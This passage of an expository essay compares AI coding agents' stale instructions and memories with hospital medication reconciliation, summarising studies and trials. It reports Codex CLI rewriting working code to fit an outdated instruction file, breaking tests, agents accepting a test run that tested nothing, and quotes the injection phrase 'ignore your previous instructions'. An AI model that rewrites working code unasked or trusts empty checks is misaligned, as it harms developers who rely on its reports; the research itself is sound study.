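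OpenAI tests this with requests where the passage of time changes the right answer. ChatGPT's success rate was 9.4% in 2024, according to Patel, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives 52.2% for 2025 and 75.1% for 2026. About a quarter of the answers are still wrong, and Patel notes that OpenAI has not released the test. The test also differs from the two experiments above, in which a later statement showed that the old one no longer held. When a trip ends, there may be no later statement, and only the date shows that the memory has expired.

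### Old rules that outrank the code

Outdated text has the most authority in instruction files. A software team that used to display messages with print commands might switch to a logging system and forget to update CLAUDE.md. The file would then still prescribe print commands, although all the existing code uses the logging system.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects with conflicts like this one and had two agents add a feature to each. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-6 Sol. Each feature required four or five choices between the convention in the instruction file and the one in the code. Every convention appeared in the file in some projects and in the code in others, so an agent's preference for a particular convention couldn't bias the result. Xu and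 Wu ran each agent on each project twice with an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file and twice without it, for 320 runs in total.

Without the extra sentence, 90.1% of choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. In one reply it listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

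Xu and Wu trace this to how the text reaches the model. Claude Code and Codex CLI both put the instruction file in a user message, and Claude Code adds a notice above it that these instructions override default behaviour. The model sees the existing code only as tool output, when the agent opens a file. AI companies train models to rank tool output below instructions, so that a web page containing "ignore your previous instructions" can't take over an agent. The same training makes the model favour an outdated line in CLAUDE.md over the code that contradicts it.

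The extra sentence was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" where documentation and code conflict, and to report each inconsistency. With this instruction, 91.4% of choices followed the code, neither agent rewrote existing modules, and the tests passed in all 160 runs. Both agents also reported the conflicts they found in every run.

This is a strong result for such a simple fix, but it doesn't show why the agents had preferred the file, because a direct order to prefer the code would probably work whatever the reason. They may have had a sensible one. The feature requests didn't mention conventions, so an agent could assume the file recorded a decision that hadn't yet been applied to the code.

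That is often the right reading of a real file. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or libraries. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. They conclude that such rules often describe the design a team wants. For example, a team might ban a library that it is phasing out. An agent given Xu and Wu's sentence would see the library throughout the existing code and probably keep using it.

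Xu and Wu tested only projects where the file was outdated. They suggest that the makers of coding agents build the rule into their products for everyone, which seems premature until someone has tested it on projects where the code is outdated instead. As with the hospital drugs in Ontario, a blanket rule could prevent one error but cause the other.

### Old paths that fail when used

Code that follows an outdated convention can still run, but an agent discovers that a file path is outdated as soon as it tries to use it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three outdated lines from active projects: a command for running tests, the location of a piece of code, and a procedure for adding a component. The researchers planted bugs in the projects and asked Claude Code to fix them, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Across 732 runs, the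 line was either left outdated, corrected or deleted.

The agents used the outdated path from the test command in 78 of 80 runs, from the procedure in 55 of 80, and from the code location in none of 84. The likely reason is that every fix in the test-command project ended with running those tests, while no task needed the file at the outdated location. To mislead an agent, an outdated line had to be in its context and the task had to lead the agent to it. Even when the bug report named the correct module, Sonnet still searched the old folder in 12 of 20 runs.

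The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whether or not the instruction line was outdated. Of the 133 runs that followed an outdated path, 130 recovered, typically within a few steps. Mehtiyev and colleagues could measure clear extra work in only one case, where Sonnet needed about 7.8 tool calls with the outdated test command and 5.8 with the corrected one.

Some of the failures were easy to miss, though. The old test folder no longer existed, so the command ran no tests. But the agents had passed its output through a second command to shorten it, and the system reported success because that second command succeeded. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the finished fix tested nothing. All 40 runs still ended with a working fix, but a false pass like this could let a bad fix through.

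The final reply mentioned the outdated line in only 21 of the 133 runs. None suggested correcting it, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the next session would start with the same outdated line. Nobody had asked the agents to edit these files, and an agent that rewrote a team's rules without being asked would cause other problems. In Xu and Wu's experiment, the agents reported every conflict they found once the extra sentence told them to, so the failure to report may be fairly easy to fix.

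Correcting the line worked better than deleting it. The agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs after its path was deleted from the procedure. But a wrong rule can be worse than no rule. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents with no written standard chose the better of two coding practices 33% of the time. They always chose it when the standard agreed with it, and never when the standard prescribed the worse one.

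### How many instruction files are out of date

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an existing documentation checker on the instruction files of 356 public projects. In 23.0% of the projects, it flagged at least one reference to code that had existed when the file was new but had since disappeared. Treude and Baltes call this figure "a feasibility signal". The flagged references were only 1.27% of the 18,048 the checker could verify, and one of the researchers inspected 50 flagged references by hand and confirmed that 32 were outdated. The checker also missed anything that developers added to a file after its first version.

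Ghimire and Damian's larger study found similar results. They checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in instruction files across 3,346 projects and estimate that 2.2% were real errors, compared with 3.5% in README files, which developers write for human readers. Instruction files are therefore no worse than other documentation at referring to files and folders correctly. When a change to the code made a mention outdated, developers fixed it 61% of the time, mostly in the same set of changes.

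The time since an instruction file was last updated may be a poor guide to whether it is still correct. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) covers 367 instruction files, with a median of 48 days since the last update. Among these, files that had gone unedited through more project changes did not have more broken references.

Even a well-staffed project can leave an outdated instruction in place for weeks. Xu and Wu found that, for 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in the repository of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, contained an instruction for agents to update a document that no longer existed.

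These counts include only instructions that a program can check against the code. The instruction about the release freeze that ended last month mentions no file or folder, so none of these methods would detect that it is outdated. Hospital studies that compare drug lists have the same limitation. The true share of outdated instructions is probably higher than these figures, by an unknown amount.

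### Files that change after the agent reads them

An agent's context can also become outdated within a single task. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent maintaining an online shop. The agent reads a settings file in which orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent says the order doesn't qualify, because the old threshold is still in its context.

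To measure this, Liu and colleagues gave agents 40 questions to answer from a folder of documents. They had altered a key sentence in each set of documents, and they restored the original as soon as the agent had read the altered version. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of the 40 questions correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24. With unaltered documents, all three answered every question correctly.

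Claude Sonnet 5's score rose only to 26 when it was told that the file had changed but not how. When the agent had to look at the exact changes before answering, it reached 36 but used nearly twice as many tokens. Liu and colleagues' system, which updates or removes the outdated text in the context, brought all three models to 40.

The test is harsh because every file changed at the worst possible moment, which must be rare in practice. It may also be too lenient, since the questions concern real-world facts and a model could sometimes have known the right answer without the documents. Such changes are most likely where several agents, or agents and people, edit the same files at once. Claude Code's copy of an instruction file can become outdated in the same way.

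### How these causes compare with those in hospitals

Salanitro and colleagues' distinction between history errors and reconciliation errors fits agents fairly well. Patel's agents made history errors, because their notes were already wrong when they received the question. The models in STALE made something closer to reconciliation errors, because they had the right information and still used the wrong fact.

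The proportions may be different for agents, however. In the MARQUIS hospitals, most discrepancies were history errors. In LightMem, about 70% of the wrong answers to direct questions came after the system had retrieved the update. That figure comes from one memory system running on an old model, so it could be unrepresentative. If it holds more widely, compiling a better list will help agents less than it helps patients.

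Knock-on invalidation, where a change in circumstances makes an earlier instruction obsolete without anyone cancelling it, also happens in hospitals. A drug given to protect the stomach during intensive care loses its purpose when the patient leaves the unit, but the chart doesn't show this. Hospital staff miss it partly because the person who started the drug is no longer treating the patient. AI models miss this kind of change even when the original instruction and the information that makes it obsolete are in the same context, so better handovers wouldn't be enough to fix the problem.

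Hospitals offer a weaker parallel to the way agents rank instructions above evidence. Medication orders carry authority too, but a nurse who sees something wrong can hold a dose and ring the doctor. Claude Code noticed the conflict almost every time, then acted on the outdated rule and mentioned the problem afterwards. It shared one difficulty with the hospital staff in Koppel and colleagues' study, who couldn't tell whether an antibiotic order had lapsed or been stopped deliberately. From the file and the code alone, an agent often can't tell which one the team means to keep.

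Mrs Midson's case is closest to the free-shipping example, since the pharmacy's prescription was correct until the hospital stopped the drug. A message might well have been enough for a pharmacist, but Claude Sonnet 5 still gave 14 wrong answers out of 40 when told that a file had changed.

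## Collecting every instruction in force

Hospital staff can't decide what to do about a patient's drugs until they know which ones the patient takes. Reconciliation therefore starts with the best possible medication history, and researchers have tested who should compile it. An agent's standing instructions need a similar inventory, but developers have so far built only parts of one.

### How staff take a medication history

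Staff start with whatever records they can get quickly, such as the family doctor's list or the orders from a recent discharge, and then interview the patient. Leapfrog Group's *Best Possible Medication History (BPMH) Quick Tips*, a pocket guide from the MARQUIS project, advises them to ask an open-ended question about what the patient takes at home rather than read out an existing list and ask if it is correct. The guide gives no reason, but an ill or tired patient may well agree to a list that contains mistakes.

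Staff then ask more specific questions, because people forget drugs they take only sometimes or once a week, and often don't think of eye drops, patches or vitamins as medicines. They also ask what each drug is for, when the patient last took it, and how many days' doses the patient missed in the past week.

The patient's answers determine how much more staff need to check. If the patient has a list or the bottles, seems completely reliable, and gives an account that roughly matches the other sources, staff can stop there. If the patient is relying on memory or can't explain why the sources differ, staff get the local pharmacy's records. If the history is still unclear, they call the patient's doctors or ask the family to bring in the bottles.

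According to AHRQ, the ideal pair of sources is the patient and something objective, such as the pharmacy's record of what it dispensed. In one case AHRQ discusses, a patient arrived with low blood sugar and a disturbed brain state, and probably couldn't describe his medicines. The team might have learned from a second source that he was on insulin. But pharmacy records don't show whether the patient took the drugs, and they omit drugs supplied elsewhere. Mrs Midson's pharmacy, for example, had no record of her apixaban.

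For each drug, staff write down the name, the formulation (such as slow-release tablets), the dose, how the patient takes it and how often. The guide doesn't list the reason for taking the drug. It suggests asking about the reason mainly because the answer may remind the patient of other drugs. Leaving the reason off the list seems a mistake, since whether to continue a drug often depends on why the patient takes it.

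A history should also include drugs that patients take against advice. The American Medical Informatics Association, in *Medication Reconciliation Best Practices*, tells hospitals to set clear rules for reviewing expired and discontinued drugs that patients may still be using. Such drugs are common. Uhlenhopp, Aguilar and colleagues (2020), in *Hospital-Wide Medication Reconciliation Program*, studied 817 patients at a hospital in Des Moines, where technicians checked patients' own accounts against other sources. In 59% of the histories, the patient reported at least one drug that the technician concluded they should not be taking, often because a doctor had already stopped it. Comparing the patient's account with pharmacy or clinic records can therefore catch commission errors, but only if someone recorded that the drug was stopped.

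Staff don't always consult the pharmacy. In a Beirut study by Karaoui and colleagues, the students who took medication histories interviewed 70% of the patients and examined medicine containers for 56%, but pharmacy records do not appear among their sources. They took an average of 11 minutes per patient.

### Pharmacists, technicians and usual care

*Improving admission medication reconciliation with pharmacists or pharmacy technicians* (Pevnick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial of who should take patients' medication histories. In early 2014, the trial enrolled 306 emergency patients who were about to be admitted to Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. All were at high risk of drug errors, for example because they took at least ten long-term prescription drugs or used insulin. Their electronic records listed 15 drugs on average.

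One group received usual care, in which the medication history depended on old records and whatever the nurses and doctors had time to ask. In the second group, a pharmacist took the history, and in the third, a pharmacy technician took it and presented it to a pharmacist for approval. The pharmacy staff tried to finish before the doctor wrote any admission orders. The timing mattered because the hospital's software let doctors turn the medication list, including any mistakes, into orders with a few clicks.

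The next day, an expert pharmacist took a fuller history from each patient and counted the errors in the original. The researchers graded each error as significant (1 point), serious (4 points) or life-threatening (9 points), and added up the points for each patient. Doctors then judged which history errors had led to errors in the admission orders.

| Average per patient | Usual care (95 patients) | Pharmacist (94) | Technician (89) |
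|---|---|---|---|
| History errors | 8.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Severity score for history errors | 23.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Resulting errors in orders | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Serious or life-threatening errors in orders | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Under usual care, 59% of patients had at least one serious or life-threatening error in their orders, compared with 16% when pharmacy staff took the medication history.

The main weakness is the expert's check, which started from the first history. The experts also knew who had taken that history, and some had co-written the study. An expert who began with a colleague's careful list may have looked less hard for mistakes than one who began with a hurried list, which would exaggerate the difference. This bias probably can't explain a gap as large as 8.0 against 1.4.

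The expert never checked another 28 patients. Pevnick and colleagues recalculated the severity scores using the worst possible assumptions about these patients, and pharmacy staff still did clearly better, with scores of 9.0 and 13.8 compared with 22.0. The trial was too small to show whether better histories shortened hospital stays or prevented readmissions.

### Why dedicated staff do better, and what they cost

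Time is probably a large part of the explanation. Before the hospital in Des Moines hired technicians, its nurses spent an average of 5.7 minutes on a history and took one for fewer than half of patients. The technicians spent 28.5 minutes and took one for 97% of patients. Nguyen, Shane and colleagues (2017) timed 30 histories at Cedars-Sinai for *A Time and Motion Study of Pharmacists and Pharmacy Technicians* and found that pharmacists needed 58.5 minutes and technicians 79.4.

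Training matters too. The Cedars-Sinai staff had 8 to 16 hours of teaching, watched an expert take at least five histories, and then took at least five under observation. Technicians know much less about drugs than pharmacists do, yet they made about as few errors, so time and a fixed procedure may matter more than clinical knowledge. But a pharmacist spent an average of 26 minutes supervising each history a technician took. Similarly, East London Foundation Trust (2025) lets a trained technician compile the list but makes a pharmacist responsible for its accuracy.

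Technicians don't always improve matters. The systematic review *What is the evidence that a pharmacy team working in an acute ...* includes a study by Cater and colleagues of 188 emergency patients in North Carolina. Patients had an average of 3.14 unjustified changes to their medication when technicians did the work and 3.17 when doctors did. The study was not randomised and its data date from 2008, so it is weaker evidence than the Cedars-Sinai trial, but it suggests that giving the job to a technician isn't enough by itself.

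Broader evidence supports giving reconciliation to pharmacy staff. *Pharmacy-led medication reconciliation programmes at hospital transitions* (2016), a meta-analysis, found that these programmes cut the share of patients with discrepancies by 66% when carried out at either admission or discharge. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that an analysis of MARQUIS2, the larger follow-up to MARQUIS, also ranked history-taking in the emergency department among the most effective measures. *Implementation strategies in the context of medication reconciliation* (Stolldorf, Ridner and colleagues, 2021) describes how some MARQUIS2 hospitals gave pharmacists dedicated time for reconciliation in place of nurses and doctors.

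Hospitals with few pharmacists can reserve them for the riskiest patients. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *MARQUIS Implementation Manual* (2014) gives the example of a nurse who takes the medication history of low-risk patients and calls a pharmacist for the rest. According to Uhlenhopp and colleagues, the society also recommends that different people take the history and write the admission orders, because a second person finds more unintentional discrepancies.

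Nguyen and colleagues estimated that, at 2015 wages, the labour cost of taking a medication history was $55.91 when a pharmacist took it and $45.00 when a technician did. Technicians earned about a quarter as much per hour as pharmacists, but $24.85 of the $45.00 paid for the supervising pharmacist's time. The study covered only 30 histories, so the difference could be due to chance.

It is less certain whether the expense pays for itself. Uhlenhopp and colleagues estimate that their programme avoids $210 in costs per patient, assuming that 0.9% of errors cause harm and that each injury costs $4,056. The harm rate is cautious, but the calculation treats every mistake in a patient's medication history as an error that would have affected treatment. In the Cedars-Sinai trial, only 41% of history errors clearly led to an error in the orders. In the UK, Cadman, Wright and colleagues (2017) wrote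 in *Pharmacist provided medicines reconciliation within 24 hours of admission and on discharge* that the cost-effectiveness of reconciliation by pharmacy staff within 24 hours of admission was unknown, although the government was already recommending it for every patient.

### An instruction inventory for an agent

The equivalent for an agent begins with a list of every place that can hold an instruction. For a coding agent such as Claude Code, these are:

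1. instruction files for the project, for particular folders and for each developer, plus any documents they refer to;
2. notes in the memory store;
3. the current conversation, summaries from compaction, and transcripts of earlier sessions;
4. prompts and definition files for subagents;
5. hooks and settings that enforce a rule;
6. the people who give the agent instructions.

Even a small project can keep instructions in many places. In *Codified Context*, Vasilopoulos (2026) describes a multiplayer simulation that one developer built with Claude Code in 70 days of part-time work. The program had about 108,000 lines of code, and the agent's instructions and reference documents took up another 26,000 lines in 54 files.

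Each entry in the inventory needs six details. The author is the person who gave the instruction, even if the agent wrote it down, and the date is when they gave it. The scope is the set of files, actions or tasks the instruction covers, and the reason is what it is meant to achieve or prevent. A review trigger is an event after which someone should recheck the instruction, and a deletion condition is a fact that would make it safe to remove.

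Take the invented coding agent from the first section. Its inventory might look like this:

| Instruction | Where it is | Author and date | Scope | Reason | Review trigger | Deletion condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before deleting | Transcript of an old session | A developer, in the chat; date in the transcript | Unclear: that task or all tasks | Not given | A new task begins | The developer withdraws it |
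| Release freeze | Memory store | Written by the agent last month; nobody recorded who ordered it | Changes to the main code | A coming release | The planned release date | The release is out |
| Send the report to one address | Project's instruction file | In the version history | Whole project | Not given | The recipients change | The reports end |
| Send the report to another address | One developer's personal file | That developer; older, exact date unknown | That developer's sessions | Not given | The project's rule changes | The project's rule replaces it |

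The gaps show what someone still has to ask. The first row shows why searching current files isn't enough. The rule about deleting is no longer in any text the agent loads, so finding it requires reading old transcripts or asking the developer.

The invented patient's errors turn up in similar ways at a later admission. The patient doesn't mention the paused blood thinner, but the pharmacy's records show regular supplies that suddenly end. The duplicate heart drug is obvious once someone puts the two brands' boxes side by side. The acid suppressant is harder to catch because the patient takes it and the pharmacy supplies it, so the two sources match. Asking the patient what it is for offers the best chance of catching it, if the patient doesn't know. The agent's release freeze is easier to catch because the team's records show that the release went out.

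An agent should be able to compile the list faster than hospital staff can. At Cedars-Sinai, work in the electronic record took up 43% of the time spent on each patient, and a program can search files in seconds. Finding out who wanted an instruction and why would still take people's time.

No published experiment appears to have compared agents with and without a complete inventory of instructions. An inventory may help agents less than it helps hospitals, because the agents in the previous section often had the right information and still used the wrong fact. Recording the reason and the deletion condition for each instruction may therefore help more than making the inventory complete, since they state what the agent would otherwise have to infer.

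### What developers have built so far

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) catalogues six common faults in instruction files, drawn from 14 online advice articles. The researchers looked for these faults in the AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md files of 100 popular projects. They used a language model for part of the search, and one of them checked its findings. They detected at least one fault in 91 files.

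The most common faults mainly waste space. Fifty-eight files repeated style rules that other software already enforces, 42 ran to 200 lines or more, and 29 included instructions that only a few tasks need. Other faults are more relevant to outdated instructions. Fourteen files referred to another document without explaining what it was for. Sixteen contained contradictory instructions, such as two different folders for new components, and 13 of those 16 had 200 lines or more.

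Developers had never edited 24 of the files, although work continued on all of those projects. That doesn't prove the files were out of date. The catalogue lists what experienced developers advise against and doesn't measure any effect on agents. It also covers one file at a time, so it would miss the invented agent's two report rules, which are in separate files. Its six faults don't include a missing author, date or reason.

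At the start of each session, a script in Vasilopoulos's project checks which parts of the program have changed recently. If a part has changed but its description hasn't, the script adds a warning to the agent's context that the description may be outdated. Outdated descriptions had misled the agent at least twice. In one case, it wrote code that calculated combat damage from data fields the program no longer used. The code looked correct, so the mistake surfaced only in testing.

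The script only flags descriptions that might be wrong, and Vasilopoulos doesn't report how often its warnings were right. It would also miss the release freeze, because the freeze doesn't describe any part of the program. Keeping all the documents current took one to two hours a week. This is one developer's experience, without a comparison project.

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that records which memories depend on which others. In the paper's example, a memory about a hotel supports a claim, which the agent has used in a decision. When the agent learns that the hotel is sold out, the system marks the memory as superseded, the claim as needing verification and the decision as only of historical interest. Unrelated memories stay active. With a similar link between the release freeze and the release, the system would flag the freeze once the release was out.

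Wang and colleagues tested PACMI with DeepSeek V4 Pro on 300 questions about 100 invented cases. PACMI made 3 errors, while the best alternative made 29. The entire difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact was still true, which were also the hardest kind in STALE.

Most of that gain seems to come from a separate step that checks each question for outdated assumptions and warns the model about them. Without this step, PACMI got 50 of those 100 questions wrong instead of 3. When the researchers removed only dependency tracing, total errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. Each case had six earlier memories, so the model usually saw the relevant ones anyway. Tracing may matter more in a large memory store, but nobody has tested PACMI on one.

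PACMI also had the advantage of links between memories that the researchers had marked beforehand. The competing systems didn't receive these links, and a real agent wouldn't have them. Wang and colleagues say that working out such links from ordinary notes is an unsolved problem. A developer who fills in the reason for an instruction supplies one of these links by hand, which is slow but doesn't require solving that problem.

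The experiment also supports keeping old entries and marking them as superseded. A simpler system that rewrote its memories whenever something changed correctly answered only 42% of questions about the past, because it had overwritten the answers.

### Whether an agent's memory is a second source

A second source is useful if it is likely to be right where the first is wrong. An agent's notes usually add little when the first source is the agent itself. If the agent misunderstood an instruction in a conversation, its notes will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and it may have left out other instructions altogether, as the agents in Patel's experiment dropped facts. Checking an agent's account against its notes is like checking a patient's account against a list the patient wrote from memory.

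The memory store still belongs in the inventory because it may be the only place an instruction appears. But a list compiled from it should count as one source, no matter how many of its notes match. Members of the Cedars-Sinai team have proposed "universal precautions" for medication histories in electronic records, according to *Hospital Leverages Pharmacists, Trained Technicians to Reduce Medication History Errors* (2018). The term comes from infection control, where staff treat all blood as if it were infectious. Developers could similarly treat every memory note as unverified until someone has checked it against something the agent didn't write.

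For an instruction file, the second source could be the version history, provided that a person made the edit. For an instruction typed into a chat, it could be the original transcript. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends keeping such a record unaltered and separate from the memories that software extracts from it, with each memory traceable to its origin. A note that links to the user's exact words is then easy to check, but only the words count as the second source.

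A transcript shows what someone asked for, but they may have changed their mind since, so the best second source for important instructions is the person who gave them. Claude Code eventually deletes old transcripts, so a team that wants to check notes against them has to save copies.

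## Deciding what to continue, change or stop

A medication history records what the patient took before admission. A clinician authorized to prescribe then has to decide whether to continue, change, pause or stop each drug. Without that decision, nobody can tell an intended change from an error.

### The ban on blanket orders

A blanket order, such as "resume previous medications", covers all of a patient's drugs without naming them. Until the end of 2025, the Joint Commission's medication standards included this rule: "The hospital prohibits summary (blanket) orders to resume previous medications."

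The rule has no stated reason, but the invented patient from the first section shows the likely one. Suppose a doctor writes "resume previous medications" when the patient leaves intensive care. If "previous" means the drugs taken at home, the blood thinner restarts, perhaps before it is safe. If it means the drugs given in intensive care, the blood thinner stays paused and the acid suppressant continues. The nurse has to guess which list the doctor meant, and neither list reflects the patient's current condition.

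The Joint Commission's question-and-answer page *Orders*, last reviewed in April 2022, explains that under the rule, hospitals did not have to cancel and rewrite every order after a procedure or transfer, unless state law or their own policy required it. They did need a way to make sure staff followed the most recent orders without relying on blanket orders. The hospital that Koppel and colleagues studied went further than this guidance requires, because its software cancelled every drug at surgery.

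The ban is no longer a numbered requirement. The Joint Commission's *Disposition of Changes for the Hospital Program* (2025) lists it as deleted from January 1, 2026. The deletion label is used both for rules replaced by more direct requirements and for rules moved into survey guidance, and the entry names no replacement, so it doesn't show which happened to the ban. The entry also cites no federal regulation, though many neighbouring entries do, so the ban was probably the Joint Commission's own rule and not a federal one.

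Two other requirements still limit blanket orders. Each hospital needs a written policy on what makes a medication order complete, and every order must include at least the drug's name, dose, route and frequency. "Resume previous medications" includes none of these. The Joint Commission also still requires a qualified person, chosen by the hospital, to reconcile medications. But software that turns every old entry into a complete order with one click would meet the first requirement and still do what the ban was meant to prevent.

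The argument for the ban is sensible, but the Joint Commission cites no study showing that the ban reduced errors. Any effect would be hard to measure, because the ban covered every hospital the organisation accredited, leaving few similar hospitals for comparison.

### What electronic tools have achieved

Many hospitals now make these decisions on a screen that shows the patient's home drugs beside the current orders. *Impact of electronic medication reconciliation interventions on medication discrepancies at hospital transitions* (Mekonnen, Abebe and colleagues, 2016) reviewed ten studies of such tools from the US and Spain. Only one (Schnipper and colleagues, 2009) was a randomised trial.

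That cluster-randomised trial covered 322 patients at two US academic hospitals, and randomly assigned groups of patients, rather than individuals, to the new tool or to usual care. The hospitals built the tool into their ordering software and also changed how doctors, nurses and pharmacists shared the work. Patients in the tool group averaged 1.05 potentially harmful discrepancies, compared with 1.44 under usual care. This is a 28% reduction, but the data are compatible with anything from 1% to 48%.

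The people who counted the discrepancies knew each patient's group, which may have influenced their judgement. The trial also can't separate the software's effect from that of the new working routines. The benefit differed greatly between the two hospitals, which Mekonnen and colleagues link to how closely each had integrated the tool with its ordering system.

In the pooled results, the share of drugs with an unintentional discrepancy fell by 45%, but the share of patients affected and the number of discrepancies per patient did not clearly fall. These results come from different small sets of studies, so they don't necessarily conflict. Omissions fell by 80%, though this figure depends heavily on one surgical unit, where missing home drugs went from 21% of orders to none. Without that unit, the reduction is 57% and could be due to chance.

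It makes sense that a screen listing the home drugs would reduce omissions. It is less clear whether the screen also helps doctors stop drugs, because the review has no pooled result for commission errors. In one study it covers, patients took more drugs after their hospital introduced the tool. Mekonnen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more complete histories. That is plausible, but the count would also rise if the tool carried forward drugs that patients no longer needed.

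A larger cluster-randomised trial, *Effect of an Electronic Medication Reconciliation Intervention on Adverse Drug Events*, followed 3,491 patients discharged from four units of one hospital. The electronic reconciliation tool reduced medication discrepancies but made no difference to drug injuries, emergency visits or readmissions over the next 30 days.

### The trouble with "continue all"

Suppose the screen lists a patient's 15 home drugs above a "continue all" button. Clicking it amounts to a blanket order, even though it records a signed decision for each drug, because the doctor may have read only the first three.

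Using the button may be worse than leaving the drugs undecided. The next doctor sees 15 apparently deliberate choices and has little reason to question them. A pharmacist who compares the home list with the orders finds that they match, so the button could improve the hospital's error figures.

Removing the button might not help much, since a busy doctor can also click "continue" 15 times without thinking. A better screen would probably leave each choice blank and show why the patient takes the drug, so the doctor can judge whether to continue it. The studies in Mekonnen and colleagues' review don't show which screen design works better, because they compared electronic tools with care without them, not one design with another.

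Agents mostly continue every instruction by default. Claude Code loads its instruction files at the start of each session, whether or not anyone has reviewed them since the previous session. Asking people to approve the instructions wouldn't necessarily fix this, because a developer who has to confirm forty memory notes before starting work will probably confirm them all without checking each one.

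Researchers have tried three ways to make the decision without a person reviewing the full list each time.

### Deciding when new information arrives

CUPMEM, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built alongside the STALE test, decides what to do with old memories when a new conversation comes in. It first picks out anything that might change its stored information about the user. Then it looks for older memories that the new information could affect, including those on related subjects. If the user moves house, for example, it also checks notes about their commute. A language model then labels each of these memories as one to keep or as stale, replaced or unknown.

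The answering model can rely only on memories labeled "active" and treats those labeled "stale" as history. If a memory is labeled "unknown", the model can't fall back on the old value. The "unknown" label resembles an order on hold, because the question stays open until new information settles it.

With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM scored 68.0% overall and LightMem 17.8%, but the gain was uneven. Chao and colleagues report that CUPMEM scored about 90% on direct questions about whether an old fact still held and 77% on questions that wrongly assumed it did, but only 38% on ordinary requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, got 63% of the ordinary requests right with no memory system. Marking a memory as stale seems to stop the model from endorsing it, but the model must still work out what to do instead.

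STALE also doesn't test whether a system keeps memories that are still valid. Every scenario contains an outdated memory, and every question is about that memory, so a system that also retired valid ones would lose no marks. CUPMEM's score therefore shows that it avoids commission errors, but not how many omission errors it might cause. Wrongly retiring an instruction like "ask before deleting" could do more damage than keeping an outdated one.

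### Letting the latest entry win

A fixed rule takes less work. If two entries conflict, software can compare their dates and use the newer one. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) tested this on lists of numbered facts in which a higher number meant a newer fact. They gave GPT-4o-mini the same ten retrieved facts in each of three set-ups.

The model was right 67.2% of the time when it answered directly from the retrieved facts. Accuracy rose to 76.0% when the model first listed every fact that matched the question and then chose the newest, and to 78.0% when ordinary code chose from the model's list. With the longest histories, both listing methods scored 82%, compared with 61% for direct answers.

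On these figures, the model could track freshness fairly well once it had a short list, despite the paper's original title, *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*. Most of the gain came from making the list, though some may have come from other differences between the set-ups, such as the wording of the prompt. Consistent with this, Poikarayil and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as they gave it more retrieved text, even though the newest fact was always included.

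The benefit didn't carry over to a test with dated chat histories, where listing the candidates and taking the newest gave 26 right answers out of 45 and answering directly gave 29. The difference means little with so few questions, but Reddy and Challaram limit their conclusion to questions about current values with explicit version numbers or dates. Instructions in a compacted summary often have no version number or date.

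### Where the latest entry is the wrong one

Even when every entry is dated correctly, the newest may not be the one to follow. *MemTxn* (2026) describes a memory system that also follows the newest entry, and states that this rule puts entries in time order but does not establish what is true. The invented patient and coding agent show the difference between the newest entry and the true one.

| Conflict | What "latest wins" does | What should happen |
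|---|---|---|
| Blood thinner taken at home; later paused for a procedure | Keeps it paused | A doctor restarts it once it is safe |
| No acid suppressant at home; later started in intensive care | Continues it | A doctor stops it, unless there is another reason for it |
| Home brand of a heart drug; later the hospital's brand | Keeps the hospital's brand | The patient takes one brand, usually the one at home |
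| Changes to the code allowed; later a release freeze | Keeps the freeze | The freeze ends once the release is out |
| An old report address in a personal file; a newer one in the project's file | Uses the newer address | The same, if the team meant to replace the old one |

The rule removes both duplicates, although it may leave the patient with an unfamiliar brand. It gets the other three conflicts wrong because the later instruction in each was temporary. When that instruction expired, the earlier arrangement should have resumed, but nobody wrote a new entry to record this.

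Narrow exceptions cause similar trouble. Say the developer who typed "ask before deleting" is clearing out old test data and adds, "delete these without asking". If the agent lets the newer instruction replace the older one, an exception meant for one folder will stop it from asking before any deletion. *MemConflict* (2026), a test of long-term memory systems, classes such cases separately as conditional conflicts, in which each value is correct under its own condition. The agent should keep both instructions and record where each applies.

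The date of an instruction also doesn't show whether its writer had the authority to give it. A hospital would not stop a drug because a visitor wrote "no longer needed" on the chart. Similarly, if a contractor with no say over the project's data later writes in a shared document that the agent needn't ask before deleting anything, the agent should still ask, even though the contractor's statement is the newest.

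Ranking people by authority would deal with the contractor, but it can also keep an outdated instruction in force. If the team's lead ordered the release freeze and a junior developer reports that the release went out yesterday, the lead's order outranks the report, and the freeze continues. The junior developer can't overrule the lead, but the report is still good evidence that the order has served its purpose. A sound rule would have to treat permission to change an instruction separately from evidence about whether it still applies.

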